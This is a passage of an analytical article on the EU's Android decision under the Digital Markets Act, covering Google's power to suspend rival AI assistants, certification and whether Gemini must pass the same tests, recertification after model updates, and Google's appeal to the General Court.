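Wolters Kluwer complains that the decision doesn't specify how strong the evidence for a suspension must be, and that Google assembles that evidence. It compares the power to suspend to Play Protect, the Android service that disables harmful apps, and says Play Protect has a record of false alarms. A wrongful suspension could ruin a small company within weeks, even if the appeal body later restored its access. Google's terms could reduce this risk by making each suspension lapse after a few days unless someone outside Google confirms it.

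Rivals will also have less information than under the April draft, which would have required Google to prepare public versions of all its progress reports, including monthly ones. The final decision requires a public version only of the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others. Wolters Kluwer compares the draft to a fire alarm, which lets anyone who notices a problem raise it, and the final version to a police patrol, which depends on how many staff the Commission can spare.

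### Whether Gemini must pass the same test

The conditions apply to third parties. Neither the Commission's explanation nor the passages that Wolters Kluwer quotes require Gemini to obtain a certificate. A rival could argue that "non-discriminatory" conditions must also cover Google's own assistant, but Google could reply that the word only forbids treating one third party worse than another.

The rival has a better argument under Article 6(7), which allows Google to impose only strictly necessary measures. If Gemini operates other apps without meeting a condition, and Google considers this safe, it is hard to see why that condition is strictly necessary for anyone else.

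Google knows more about Gemini than about a rival's assistant. It can inspect the code, watch for problems and fix them in the next update. That may justify a shorter assessment, but it doesn't show that Gemini would pass. An outside researcher found the flaw in Chrome, Google's own browser, that let an extension take over the Gemini panel. Nobody outside Google can verify what it knows about Gemini, and the Commission rejected that kind of trust in Apple's case.

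Updates could create a less visible inequality. Google can change the model behind Gemini at any time. If a rival needs a new certificate for each new model, each release could be delayed by up to four weeks, which would be hard to reconcile with equal effectiveness. Without recertification, however, the certificate would soon describe an outdated version of the assistant. Google's terms will have to settle this, perhaps by letting a certified company release an update immediately and test it against the same attacks within a set time.

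The fairest arrangement would be for one outside body to test Gemini and its rivals with the same attacks and pass mark, and to publish the results. Any condition that Google made too strict would then hurt Gemini too. Google would also have less reason to set vague conditions, since it couldn't be sure that Gemini would pass. A certifier that depends on Google's approval would be reluctant to fail Google's main product, but users could at least compare the scores, including the score for Gemini, which most of them already have.

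### The appeal

Google challenged the Android decision on 28 September 2026 at the General Court, the EU's second-highest court. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the case as T-639/26 and reports that Google is asking the court to annul the decision in full or in part. Google's detailed arguments aren't public. Macfarlanes expects Google to argue that giving third parties access would expose users to malware and data leaks, make phones work less smoothly and discourage innovation.

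An appeal doesn't suspend the decision by itself, so Google still has to prepare for the 2027 deadlines. Google has asked the court to suspend a separate order to share search data with rivals, according to the Reuters report *Google asks EU court to suspend order to open up*, published by CNA. A Google spokesperson described that order as the one that risks serious harm. Macfarlanes wrote in November that the court hadn't officially confirmed the scope of the request.

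Google may have left Android out because a suspension requires proof of serious and irreparable harm. Google can't take back search data once a rival has it, but it could close an Android feature again with an update. The search order also takes effect sooner, in January 2027.

If the court annuls the Android decision on security grounds, Macfarlanes expects other gatekeepers to find it easier to resist similarly detailed orders. A partial annulment could instead help rivals if it removed the safeguards but kept the duty to open the features, though Google is unlikely to ask for that. Until the court rules, the draft terms due in February give rivals and the Commission their best chance to make the conditions more precise.
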